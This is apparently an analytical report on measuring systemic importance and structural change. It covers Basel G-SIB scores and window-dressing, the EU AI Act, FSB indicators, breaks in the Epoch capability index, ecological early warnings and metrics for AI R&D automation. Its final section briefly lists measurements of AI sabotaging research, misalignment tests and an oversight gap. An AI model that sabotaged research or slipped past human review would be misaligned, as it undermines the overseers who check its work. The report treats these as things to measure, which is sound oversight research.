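Equal weights also do not give the categories equal influence. A few banks dominate custody and payments, so they can score very highly on substitutability. A bank with 15 per cent of custody assets and 12 per cent of payments would get 900 points in that category even if it did no underwriting or trading. That would add 180 points to its overall score, enough to make it a G-SIB on its own. In 2013 the Committee decided that the category was having more effect than intended and capped its score at 500, which limits its contribution to the overall score to 100. The cap is probably sensible, but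 the Committee introduced it because the results looked wrong, so results that now look right are not independent evidence for the formula.

American regulators calculate a second score. It replaces substitutability with a bank's reliance on short-term wholesale funding, meaning large short-term loans from investors and other firms. It also multiplies a bank's amounts by fixed coefficients instead of dividing them by a global total. This score can reflect growth in the whole system, which the global score cannot, but it also rises when the economy grows. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed new coefficients, with annual adjustments for growth and inflation, and a different weighting for short-term funding.

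### Shrinking for the photograph

Many of the indicators measure what a bank holds on the last day of its financial year. This gives banks a reason to reduce their holdings just before that day and rebuild them afterwards, a practice regulators call window-dressing.

Suppose a bank scores 232, so its surcharge is 1.5 per cent. If it has €500 billion of risk-weighted assets, losing 3 points would cut its surcharge to 1 per cent and its capital requirement by €2.5 billion. Suppose also that the banks in the sample hold €8 trillion of assets with financial institutions, of which this bank holds €240 billion. It could lose the 3 points by cutting those holdings alone by €37 billion, or 15 per cent. Much of this lending lasts only days or weeks, so the bank may only have to delay renewing some of it until January.

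Banks seem to lower their regulatory scores deliberately. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022), in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, found that systemically important banks reduce a range of activities at the end of the year, and that this lowers their capital requirements. The reductions were larger at banks that had more to gain from a lower score and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust, which would not be explained by clients trading less over the holidays.

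Naylor and colleagues (2024) note that earlier studies had data on too few banks over too short a period, and describe a new set of bank-level data for testing whether the framework itself causes the behaviour. According to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'*, the Basel Committee's research attributes about half of the year-end contractions it observed to window-dressing by G-SIBs. An analyst who treated every December fall as manipulation would therefore have overstated the problem by a factor of about two.

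Three financial industry trade associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that the evidence of window-dressing was not robust. A stricter rule would cost their members money, which is a reason to treat their view with caution but does not show that it is wrong.

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) called the practice unacceptable and proposed using averages over the year instead of year-end values. The Committee considered averaging quarter-end, month-end or daily figures, and saw benefits in daily averaging. More frequent figures reduce the effect of a temporary cut. If the bank in the example cuts €37 billion for the last two weeks of the year, its score falls by 3 points under the year-end rule, 0.75 with quarter-end averages, 0.25 with month-end averages and about 0.1 with daily averages. With quarter-end averages, it could still get the full 3-point reduction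 by making the same cut at the end of every quarter.

The Committee does not appear to have announced a final decision. The text in force in August 2026 dates from 2021, but the Basel Committee's *Structure of the consolidated Basel Framework* (2024) lists a new version of the chapter for January 2027.

Window-dressing by a few banks also makes honest banks appear slightly more important, because it shrinks the total used to calculate every bank's score. If all banks shrank by 15 per cent, none would gain, but their customers would still find it harder to borrow or trade in December.

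### Measures based on share prices

Economists have proposed measures that use share prices, which banks cannot adjust so easily and which change every day. One of them, SRISK, estimates how much capital a bank would lack after a severe fall in the stock market:

SRISK = kD − (1 − k)(1 − L)E

D is the bank's debt, E is the market value of its shares, L is the fraction of that value the shares would lose in the crisis, and k is the fraction of its assets the bank should hold as capital, often 8 per cent. A bank with €900 billion of debt and shares worth €100 billion that would lose half their value in a crisis has an SRISK of 72 − 46 = €26 billion. A bank with twice the debt, three times the share value and the same percentage fall has an SRISK of 144 − 138 = €6 billion.

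The second bank is about twice as big, so if the two do similar business, its Basel score is about twice as high. SRISK is higher for the first bank because it depends on how well prepared a bank is, which the Basel score leaves out by design.

Another measure, CoVaR, starts from the value at risk, a loss that the financial system exceeds only in, say, the worst 5 per cent of weeks. An analyst estimates this loss when a bank is in its normal state and again when it is in distress. If the figures are 4 and 7 per cent, the bank's contribution (written ΔCoVaR) is 3 percentage points. But a bank can get a high figure without harming others, because it lent to the same property developers as they did.

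These measures capture different things, so they can rank banks differently without any of them being wrong. The Committee considers its own approach more robust than the available model-based methods. The choice is mostly theoretical for AI, because the share prices of Google and Microsoft reflect many businesses besides AI models, and a developer without traded shares has no daily price to use.

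### Business users under the EU AI Act

Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act contains the closest thing to a legal measure of dependence on an AI model. It lists seven criteria that the European Commission must consider before it designates a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk. Five are about the model itself: its parameters, training data, compute, types of input and output, and capabilities. The other two are about its reach. One is the number of registered end users, for which the law sets no figure. The other is the model's impact on the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Reaching 10,000 does not automatically classify the model as having systemic risk, because market impact is only one of the criteria.

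The business-user criterion is easy to state, but it counts a model's customers without measuring how much they depend on it. In the terms used for ecological networks, it counts links and ignores their strength. A model that forty hospitals and banks cannot operate without would not meet the criterion, even though one that twelve thousand small firms use to tidy up their emails would.

As with supply contracts, it is unclear how to count companies that download an open-weight model or use one through a cloud service. If the Commission does not count them, a developer could window-dress all year, staying under 10,000 by selling through a few large resellers.

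In a paper on compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users to identify the most widely used models. Unlike compute, the number of users is unknown before deployment. I think this matters less for dependence than for dangerous capabilities, because a model can do harm on its first day but no one can depend on it until they use it. Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews of the compute thresholds. The figure of 10,000 also needs regular review, since more businesses sign up for AI services every year.

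### Dependence on AI in finance

Financial regulators have the most detailed plans for measuring dependence on AI companies. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and publishes the G-SIB list, set them out in the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). It groups its suggested indicators by what they are meant to show:

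- for reliance on outsiders, the share of a firm's AI applications that other companies supply, and the share that use pre-trained models
- for criticality, the number of AI services whose failure would seriously impair the firm
- for concentration, the number of those critical services that depend on one provider or on closely connected providers
- for substitutability, the cost and performance of rival services, and the time and money needed to switch
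- for systemic importance, the number of systemically important institutions whose critical operations rely on outside AI services, and their share of the financial sector's assets

Several of these, such as the time needed to switch, come closer to measuring interaction strength than anything in the public data on AI suppliers. But the FSB only lists them as options and proposes no weights, formula or threshold for a score.

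Most of the data do not exist yet. The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collect some data on the use of AI, but fewer than half do so every year and none more often. They define AI differently, and so do the firms they supervise. A bank that modifies a model from another company may report it as "third-party" or "internally developed", so two banks with the same dependence can report it differently.

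The most important indicators have the least data. Only a few authorities try to find out which AI services are critical, and they tend to rely on the firms' own judgement. The FSB found little evidence that anyone assesses substitutability in depth. The public leaderboards it suggests using would help only in part, because a rival model with the same benchmark score may take months to install and may make the same mistakes. Surveys generally leave out the AI companies, many of which are outside financial supervisors' authority.

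The FSB considers British surveys among the best public sources. In 2024, firms reported that other companies had implemented 33 per cent of their AI uses, up from 17 per cent two years earlier. The top three model providers made up 44 per cent of all the providers firms named, up from 18 per cent. Dependence on third parties seems to be growing and becoming more concentrated. However, firms rated only about 16 per cent of the third-party uses as highly material, which is about 5 per cent of all their AI uses. The 44 per cent figure reflects how often firms named a provider, not how much they relied on it, so a bank that uses a model to summarise meetings counts as much as one that uses it to detect fraud.

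The FSB followed this up in 2026 with advice to firms instead of a common data collection. Its final report, published in October, recommends 12 practices, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). One of these voluntary practices is to manage dependence on outside AI providers, including concentration in the supply chain. The FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, told G20 finance ministers that safe AI adoption would stay on the FSB's agenda in 2027, as Basar (2026) reports in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*.

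### Which parts of the score would carry over

Some of the Basel inputs have an obvious AI counterpart, and others have none.

| Basel input | Closest AI counterpart | Can outsiders get the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Total exposures | Tokens served, or revenue from AI | Only for some platforms and companies |
| Cross-border claims and liabilities | Use of a model outside its provider's home country | Mostly not |
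| Assets and liabilities with other financial institutions | Supply and purchase contracts with other AI companies | The existence of many deals, but rarely reliable amounts |
| Securities issued | The provider's own shares and debt | Yes, if the company is listed |
| Custody and payments | Critical operations that run on the provider's models | A few surveys |
| Underwriting and trading volume | None | – |
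| Derivatives and assets without a market price | None | – |

The AI counterpart for securities is exact but not very useful, because it would show who loses money if an AI company goes bankrupt rather than whose systems stop working. The complexity category is meant to indicate how long it would take to wind up a failed bank. The AI equivalent might be how long it would take to move a failed provider's customers elsewhere, but none of the banking indicators would help to measure that.

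Dependence on an AI provider is closer to Basel's substitutability category than to its interconnectedness category. If an AI provider fails, its customers lose a service, as they would if a large payments bank closed, whereas interconnectedness concerns the money that institutions lose when a bank they lent to fails. Despite their name, the interconnectedness indicators would measure AI companies' finances, not how much customers depend on them.

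Another obstacle is that critical AI operations have no common unit, whereas nearly every Basel indicator is an amount of money, so a supervisor can add a loan to a bond. One bank may list its whole fraud-detection system as a single operation, while another lists a similar system as twelve. Regulators could fix this with a shared definition and compulsory reporting, much as they did for banks, but the FSB's members have not even agreed on a definition of AI.

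A share-based formula would also be a poor choice for an industry growing so quickly. Suppose a provider supports 40 of the 100 critical operations that run on AI in a country's banks, and five years later it supports 400 of 1,000. Its score under the Basel formula is 4,000 both times, though its failure would stop ten times as many operations in the second case. Regulators would need to publish the number of operations alongside the share. They would also need to average both over the year, so that a provider or bank could not lower them just for the reporting date.

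## Structural change: breaks and early warnings in time series

Structural change only shows up in a series of measurements over time, whereas a bank's score describes its position at one date. Analysts can search past data for the date when a trend changed, or look for signs that a change is coming. By searching past data, they have found good evidence that AI capabilities began to improve faster in 2024. Ecologists have methods for detecting early warnings, but these often fail even in well-studied lakes, and hardly any AI data are suitable for them.

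### One scale from many benchmarks

A single benchmark is a poor basis for a long trend because it distinguishes between models only for a while. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* compares benchmarks to instruments that respond over part of a range. Nearly every early model scores close to zero, and nearly every later one close to 100 per cent.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining 41 benchmarks into one scale. It treats capability as a latent variable, using a formula that Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes from educational testing, where it serves to compare students who sat different exams:

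expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as C passes D. A model should score 50 per cent when C equals D. Epoch estimates all three together from a table of benchmark results, without using release dates or training compute. This is possible because many models have results on several of the same benchmarks.

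For example, ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI, but only from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML.

Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method, in part as a way to detect a rapid acceleration in capabilities.

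A single score is based on the assumption that models improve in roughly the same way at everything, which is only partly true. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra the highest score overall and in mathematics, but puts it three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. A high score also does not mean that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

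METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the other widely used series. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It was about 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, though the confidence interval for Opus runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes.

### Finding the 2024 break

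To look for a break, Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a new ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted a straight line to their scores, and then a line with one bend:

C = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Here t is time and T is the date of the bend. The slope is b before T and b + c after it. Epoch tried 5,000 values of T and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, which was 8 April 2024. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, an acceleration of 85 per cent, which Epoch rounds to 90.

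A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has two more adjustable numbers. The Akaike criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian criterion (BIC) therefore add a penalty for each extra number, and a lower score is better. The penalty is 2 points on AIC and the logarithm of the number of observations on BIC, which is 2.8 here. The two extra numbers added 4 points to the bent line's AIC and 5.7 to its BIC, but its closer fit lowered both scores by about 9. The bent line therefore scored better on both, with an AIC of 43.6 against 48.8 and a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4. When Epoch resampled the data at random 2,000 times, the bent line scored better 90 per cent of the time on AIC and about 80 per cent on BIC.

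The size and date of the break are much less certain than its existence. Epoch's 90 per cent intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes, and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Only six of the 17 records came before the break, and four of those belong to models from before 2023 with few benchmark results. Epoch found that leaving out the pre-2023 models did not change its conclusions much. Trying 5,000 dates also gives random variation many chances to look like a break. AIC and BIC count the date as only one extra parameter, which is probably too small a penalty.

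Epoch found that growth in METR's series, measured on a logarithmic scale, accelerated by 40 per cent in October 2024. This is equivalent to a doubling time falling from seven months to five. The two results support each other less than they seem to, because the index now includes METR's time horizons as an input, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

The bent line had outperformed only a straight line, so a smooth curve might have done just as well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight shapes, including exponential and hyperbolic curves, on four measures of capability. To test how well each shape forecast, Epoch fitted it to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process.

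Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across the three, two separate lines fit best, one for reasoning models such as o1 and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several smooth curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so the evidence is stronger for faster progress than for a sudden break.

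WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each of its tasks and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which companies have recently trained them. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a test could easily miss a break. The three measures that did accelerate lean towards programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works well, so progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere.

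April 2024 is an odd date for the change if reasoning models caused it, because OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. The method probably explains the early date. In Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the trend for reasoning models starts at 137.3 points, when the trend for other models had reached only 132.6. A line that can bend but not jump has to steepen early to cover those 4.7 points. Extended backwards, the two trends cross in February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model came out.

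### A second break in 2026?

The September analysis puts progress at 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 for the earlier kind of model. On that trend, a record-setting model released in early November 2026 would have scored about 168 (90 per cent prediction interval: 164 to 174). *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it a week later.

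A score at the very top of the interval suggests a further acceleration but is far from proof of one. The apparent speed also depends on the starting point. From the June 2026 record of 162.5, the index rose about 27 points a year, but no model had set a record that summer, so starting in June makes the rise look faster. From December 2025, the rate is about 21 points a year.

Part of the rise may come from the index itself, because Epoch re-estimates every score when it adds results. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 to 169, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 150 in the September data to 152 on its current page, Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*. That page also gives the highest score of any model as 173 rather than 174. Comparing November's scores with September's trend therefore mixes two versions of the scale. Refitting the trend to the new scores would probably raise it a little and shrink the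 surplus.

When Epoch tested for the 2024 bend, 11 records had followed it, whereas a bend in the autumn of 2026 would have only two or three. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall faster in early 2026, which makes a real acceleration more plausible. Still, we need several more records to tell a change of trend from a few unusually strong results that autumn.

Nobody seems to have tested whether harm increases when the index rises faster. The closest evidence is in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which report polls of American adults in June and September 2026. The share who had experienced a cyber incident did not detectably increase, although the record score rose over the same months. Three months is a short time for new capabilities to reach criminals, and such a poll would not detect a rare but very serious attack.

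### Breaks that come from the scoring

A trend can also bend because of how researchers score a test. If a task requires ten correct tokens and the model's errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

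Per-token accuracy rises by the same amount in each row, but the exact-match score barely moves at first and then jumps from 0.11 to 0.60.

Researchers have disputed whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected many tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. If harmless abilities could appear like this, dangerous ones might too, and tests on smaller models would give no warning. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, the scores improved smoothly with size.

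Their reply is convincing about what happens inside the models, but the jumps still matter. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, and a ten-step cyberattack that fails if any step fails would go from rarely working to usually working as the success rate per step rose from 0.80 to 0.95. The partial-credit score is better for forecasting, but the exact-match score better reflects the potential damage. Someone who watched only the exact-match score would see a break even though the underlying ability had improved steadily.

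### How token budgets change the trend

Another part of the instrument is the amount of computing an AI agent may use before the evaluator stops it, usually set as a limit on tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2026, reports what happened when researchers raised that limit. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had a time horizon of about 2 hours on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With 50 million tokens it was about 14 hours. (AISI's horizon requires success 80 per cent of the time, so it is stricter than METR's usual one.)

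The number of tokens a task needs grows roughly in proportion to the time it takes a person, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model could complete one simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. The limit matters less where agents cannot check their own work. For example, on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget.

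Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, with the smaller budget, that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. If that trend were 60 per cent steeper, they would double every 2.9 months.

Evaluators can keep the series comparable by fixing the limit, but this may hide an acceleration, and raising the limit halfway through may create a spurious one. AISI therefore tests each model at several budgets and reports the whole curve. This is more expensive, but it lets an analyst compare models at the same budget and see whether the scores were still rising when the test stopped.

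### Acceleration depends on the scale

Suppose a model's time horizon is 10 minutes, and successors released every six months reach 20, 40 and 80 minutes. Measured in minutes, progress is accelerating, because the gains are 10, 20 and 40. On a logarithmic scale it is steady, at one doubling every six months. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim that progress has accelerated needs to include the scale.

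The ECI has the same problem in a less obvious form. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the size of a point is arbitrary and that only relative changes in slope are meaningful. Doubling every score would double both slopes and leave the 85 per cent acceleration unchanged. But comparing the slopes assumes that a point means the same at 150 as at 110. If points above 130 were worth half as much, the models would stay in the same order, but the slopes before and after the break would be about 8.3 and 7.7, and the acceleration would disappear.

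Epoch rules this out in its scale by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. The assumption is reasonable but hard to check, because few benchmarks are informative about both 2022 and 2026 models. METR's time horizons give a rough comparison. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. If that ratio had held throughout, the two series would have accelerated by the same percentage. The estimates are 85 and 40 per cent. Both are uncertain, but the difference is a reason not to rely on either alone.

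### Slowing down before a shift

The break appears in Epoch's data, which ran to December 2025, 20 months after it happened. Ecologists want warning of a change before it happens, because some changes are very hard to undo.

*Regime Shifts in the Anthropocene* (Rocha, Peterson and Biggs, 2015) describes regime shifts as surprising, large and persistent changes in the function and structure of ecosystems, and compares 25 kinds. In one of the best established, fertiliser and sewage run into a clear lake for years with little visible effect, and then the water turns murky and toxic algae bloom. The tipping point is the pollution level at which the clear state stops being stable. Reducing pollution to just below that level does not bring back the clear water, because the murky state is stable there too. The lake recovers only at a second, much lower level.

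Systems near a tipping point recover more slowly from small disturbances. Ecologists call this critical slowing down, and it is a possible warning sign. In May's stability test, the eigenvalue closest to zero sets the speed of recovery, so a system that is barely stable recovers very slowly. Kuiper, Kooi and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Theories for Ecosystem Stability Through Structural Sensitivity Analysis of Ecological Models*, explain that the method is based on the hope that the speed of recovery from small disturbances indicates how large a disturbance the system could survive.

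Ecologists can look for slowing down without disturbing the lake themselves, because weather does it for them. A simple model is

x(t + 1) = φ × x(t) + noise

where x is the distance from equilibrium and φ is the share of it that remains one step later. φ is also the lag-one autocorrelation, meaning the correlation between each observation and the next. The variance of x is

variance = noise variance / (1 − φ²)

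If φ is 0.5, the variance of the series is 1/(1 − 0.25), or 1.33 times that of the noise. If φ rises to 0.9, the variance is 1/(1 − 0.81), or 5.26 times that of the noise. After five steps, 3 per cent of a disturbance remains when φ is 0.5, and 59 per cent when it is 0.9. An analyst can therefore calculate the autocorrelation and the variance over a moving window and treat a rise in both as a warning.

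### False alarms and missed shifts

Variance on its own is a poor warning sign. The rise from 1.33 to 5.26 is almost exactly what would happen if φ stayed at 0.5 and the disturbances doubled in size. A few stormy years could do that to a lake far from a tipping point. Autocorrelation can mislead too, for example if the weather starts to change more slowly.

Tests on real and simulated systems have been discouraging. In *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, Gsell and colleagues (2016) applied four indicators to long records from five of the world's best-monitored freshwater ecosystems, all of which had undergone sudden and lasting changes. Most of the records contained some warning, but the indicators often disagreed, and Gsell and colleagues concluded that the indicators were not yet reliable.

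Testing early warning indicators only on systems that collapsed also makes them look more reliable than they are. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated systems that sometimes collapsed by chance, with no tipping point approaching. When they selected only the simulations that collapsed, as a researcher working from historical records would, the usual indicators gave too many false alarms.

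Even a fairly accurate test would mostly give false alarms if shifts are rare. Suppose 2 per cent of years are followed by a regime shift, and a test sounds an alarm in 80 per cent of those years but also in 10 per cent of the others. Only about one alarm in seven would be real.

Some shifts happen before the system reaches a tipping point. Chaparro-Pedraza (2021), in *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems*, modelled a population that can adapt to environmental stress by evolving. If it has time to adapt, it survives at any stress level up to 2.2. Without evolution, it collapses at 1.95. The population survives when stress rises to 2.0 over 100 days but collapses when the same rise takes 50 days, even though 2.0 is below its tipping point of 2.2.

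Measuring only the distance to the tipping point would indicate a safe margin in both cases. The comparison with AI is loose, but institutions also adapt, and the model shows why the speed of a change can matter as well as its size. A law or security practice that could cope with a given level of AI capability after ten years of adjustment might fail if that level arrived in two years.

### Which AI data could support a warning

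The method needs a particular kind of data:

- a stable state, or at least a steady pattern, that the system returns to after a disturbance
- measurements frequent enough to follow each recovery
- a long record from before the shift
- a measuring instrument that stays the same
- conditions that change slowly compared with the time the system takes to recover

Detecting a change in φ requires a long record. The standard error of an estimate of φ is roughly √((1 − φ²)/n), where n is the number of observations. To distinguish a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 from chance, an analyst would need about 125 observations in each of the two periods, which is about four months of daily data, ten years of monthly data or 31 years of quarterly data.

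| AI series | Frequency | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| ECI records | 13 between September 2024 and June 2026 | A record can never fall, and Epoch revises the scores |
| METR time horizons | One for each model tested | Very wide margins of error |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | Quarterly | Grows about 2.5-fold a year |
| Share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI | Monthly | Rose from 4 to 25 per cent between April and August 2026 |
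| Tokens used on OpenRouter | Daily | Rapid growth on a single platform |
| Requests and delays at one AI service | Every minute or faster | The company keeps the records |

The capability series are the least suitable for early-warning tests because they have few observations and no level to return to. Filling in the days between releases by carrying the record forward, as Epoch sometimes does, is fine for comparing trends but would not help here. A series that stays flat for weeks at a time has an autocorrelation close to 1 whatever is happening in AI, so the test would raise an alarm caused entirely by the filling-in.

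OpenRouter's daily figures are frequent enough for early-warning analysis and already cover more than two years. An analyst could subtract the growth trend and study what is left, but the result would depend on how they drew the trend. When use grows fivefold in three months, as it did in early 2025, a small change to the trend can make a slow recovery look fast.

Only the records of individual AI services seem to meet most of the requirements. Traffic follows a regular daily pattern, surges disturb it many times a week, and a queue of requests takes longer to clear as the computers approach full capacity. This is a real case of slowing down, and a company could check its logs to see whether recovery times had lengthened before past outages. If they had, the company could use longer recovery times as a warning of the next outage, but they would not help to predict a lasting change in what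 AI systems can do or in who depends on them.

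## Automation of AI research: several indicators and inside access

AI has begun to take over AI research, and AI companies also hold most of the records needed to track this structural change. Until recently, progress depended on how many researchers a company had and how much computing power they could use. As AI does more of the research, the number of people matters less, and each model can help build the next one sooner. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published measurements of how far this change has gone, and Anthropic let an outside evaluator examine its internal data.

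### Fourteen metrics for three constructs

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) divides the subject into three constructs. The extent of automation is how much of the work AI does, from thinking of ideas to running experiments and analysing the results. AI progress is how fast capabilities and safety research advance. Oversight is how well people understand and control the research process. Automation could improve oversight by freeing researchers to check more work, or weaken it by leaving nobody who understands the code.

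They also distinguish the oversight a laboratory needs, the oversight it achieves and the oversight it could achieve. Suppose agents produce 700 changes a week that need checking, and the staff check 400 but could check 500. The oversight gap is 300 changes, and 100 of those are due to unused capacity, which hiring more reviewers would not fix.

The table lists their 14 metrics. The last column gives their feasibility ratings for the first five and, for the others, the effort required according to their recommendations to companies.

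| Metric | Constructs | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Extent, progress | High |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | All three | Moderate |
| Tests of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage | Oversight | Low to moderate |
| Misalignment tests | Oversight | High |
| Compute efficiency | Extent, progress | Moderate to high |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | All three | Among the most straightforward |
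| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Extent, oversight | A feasible starting point |
| How researchers spend their time | Extent, oversight | A feasible starting point |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Oversight | The most effort |
| Incidents of AI subverting research | Oversight | Somewhat more effort |
| Number and performance of researchers | All three | Relatively straightforward |
| Distribution of compute use | Extent | Relatively straightforward |
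| Compute as a share of research spending | Extent | Relatively straightforward |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | Extent, oversight | A feasible starting point |

Chan and colleagues say that the oversight gap is what ultimately matters, but the metric that tracks it most directly, defects in AI-generated work, takes the most effort. The easy metrics mostly come from company accounts and show the extent of automation only indirectly. Capability tests are also easy to run, but models can quickly reach the top of the scale. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

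### What three of the metrics could miss

Compute efficiency is the yearly percentage reduction in the compute needed to reach a fixed score. If a score that took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP last year takes 4 × 10²⁴ this year, the reduction is 50 per cent. This percentage understates acceleration. If the yearly improvement went from fourfold to sixteenfold, which is twice the pace on a logarithmic scale, the reduction would rise only from 75 to 94 per cent. The metric also cannot distinguish automation from other causes of improvement. A company that hires twice as many researchers and buys them more chips may improve its efficiency faster without automating anything.

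The defects metric is the share of a laboratory's AI-generated code and analyses recorded as faulty, broken down by how closely people oversaw the work. Suppose agents write 1,000 code changes a month and 4 per cent have defects. A year later they write 8,000 a month and 2 per cent have defects. The rate has halved, but the number of faulty changes has risen from 40 to 160 a month, and finding them means checking eight times as much code. Comparisons between levels of oversight can also mislead, because if reviewers concentrate on the riskiest changes, closely reviewed code may have more defects than code that nobody checked. Undetected defects also make the measured rate lower than the true rate.

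The third metric, the distribution of compute use, shows how a laboratory divides its computing power between activities such as training, experiments and running its own AI agents. Automation could shift compute towards running agents. But if a new model does the same work with a fifth of the compute, agents could do five times as much research while their share stays the same. Experiments launched by agents may also be recorded under "experiments", with nothing to distinguish them from those launched by people. Companies also need common categories, because reinforcement learning involves running a model many times, which one company could record as training and another as inference.

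An episode at OpenAI shows why the breakdown is still useful. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed, compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent over the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models went from about a quarter of this compute to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2 per cent, so an outsider who saw only the total would have seen almost no sign of the restriction.

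### The first figures from laboratories

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee and intervene in what agents do on the company's systems, and how the company allocates compute. None of these three directly measures AI progress. The headline figure was that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum.

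According to OpenAI's September figures, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human work in mid-August. Before June, agents ran for less time in total than people worked.

OpenAI also estimated how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them, grouping the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several of these groups, but agents still needed a lot of human steering, especially on complex tasks.

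OpenAI's success rates cover only the tasks researchers choose to hand over, while Anthropic's 26 per cent is a share of research as a whole. Suppose two laboratories have 1,000 tasks each. The first gives 300 to agents, which complete 150, and the second gives them 650, of which they complete 260. The first has the higher success rate, 50 per cent against 40, but AI has done only 15 per cent of its tasks, compared with 26 per cent at the second. A share based on OpenAI's running-time figure would be different again, at 76 per cent of all working time (3.1 days out of every 4.1).

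A success rate can also rise without agents improving at anything. Suppose agents succeed at 80 per cent of monitoring tasks and 30 per cent of coding tasks. If their tasks are split evenly between the two, the average is 55 per cent. If monitoring grows to 80 per cent of the tasks, the average rises to 70 per cent.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 30 fail and 30 are unclear, this method gives a success rate of 57 per cent, while the true rate could be from 40 to 70 per cent. Counting only unaided successes would also cut the success rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks by more than half, because over half of the successful tasks of that length in OpenAI's data involved at least one human intervention.

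### Faster work and faster progress

Even a perfect count of the work that AI does would not measure how much faster models improve as a result. Participants in METR's (2026) survey of AI use reported a median threefold increase in speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. Some of the tasks they now do quickly may be ones they would not have bothered to do before.

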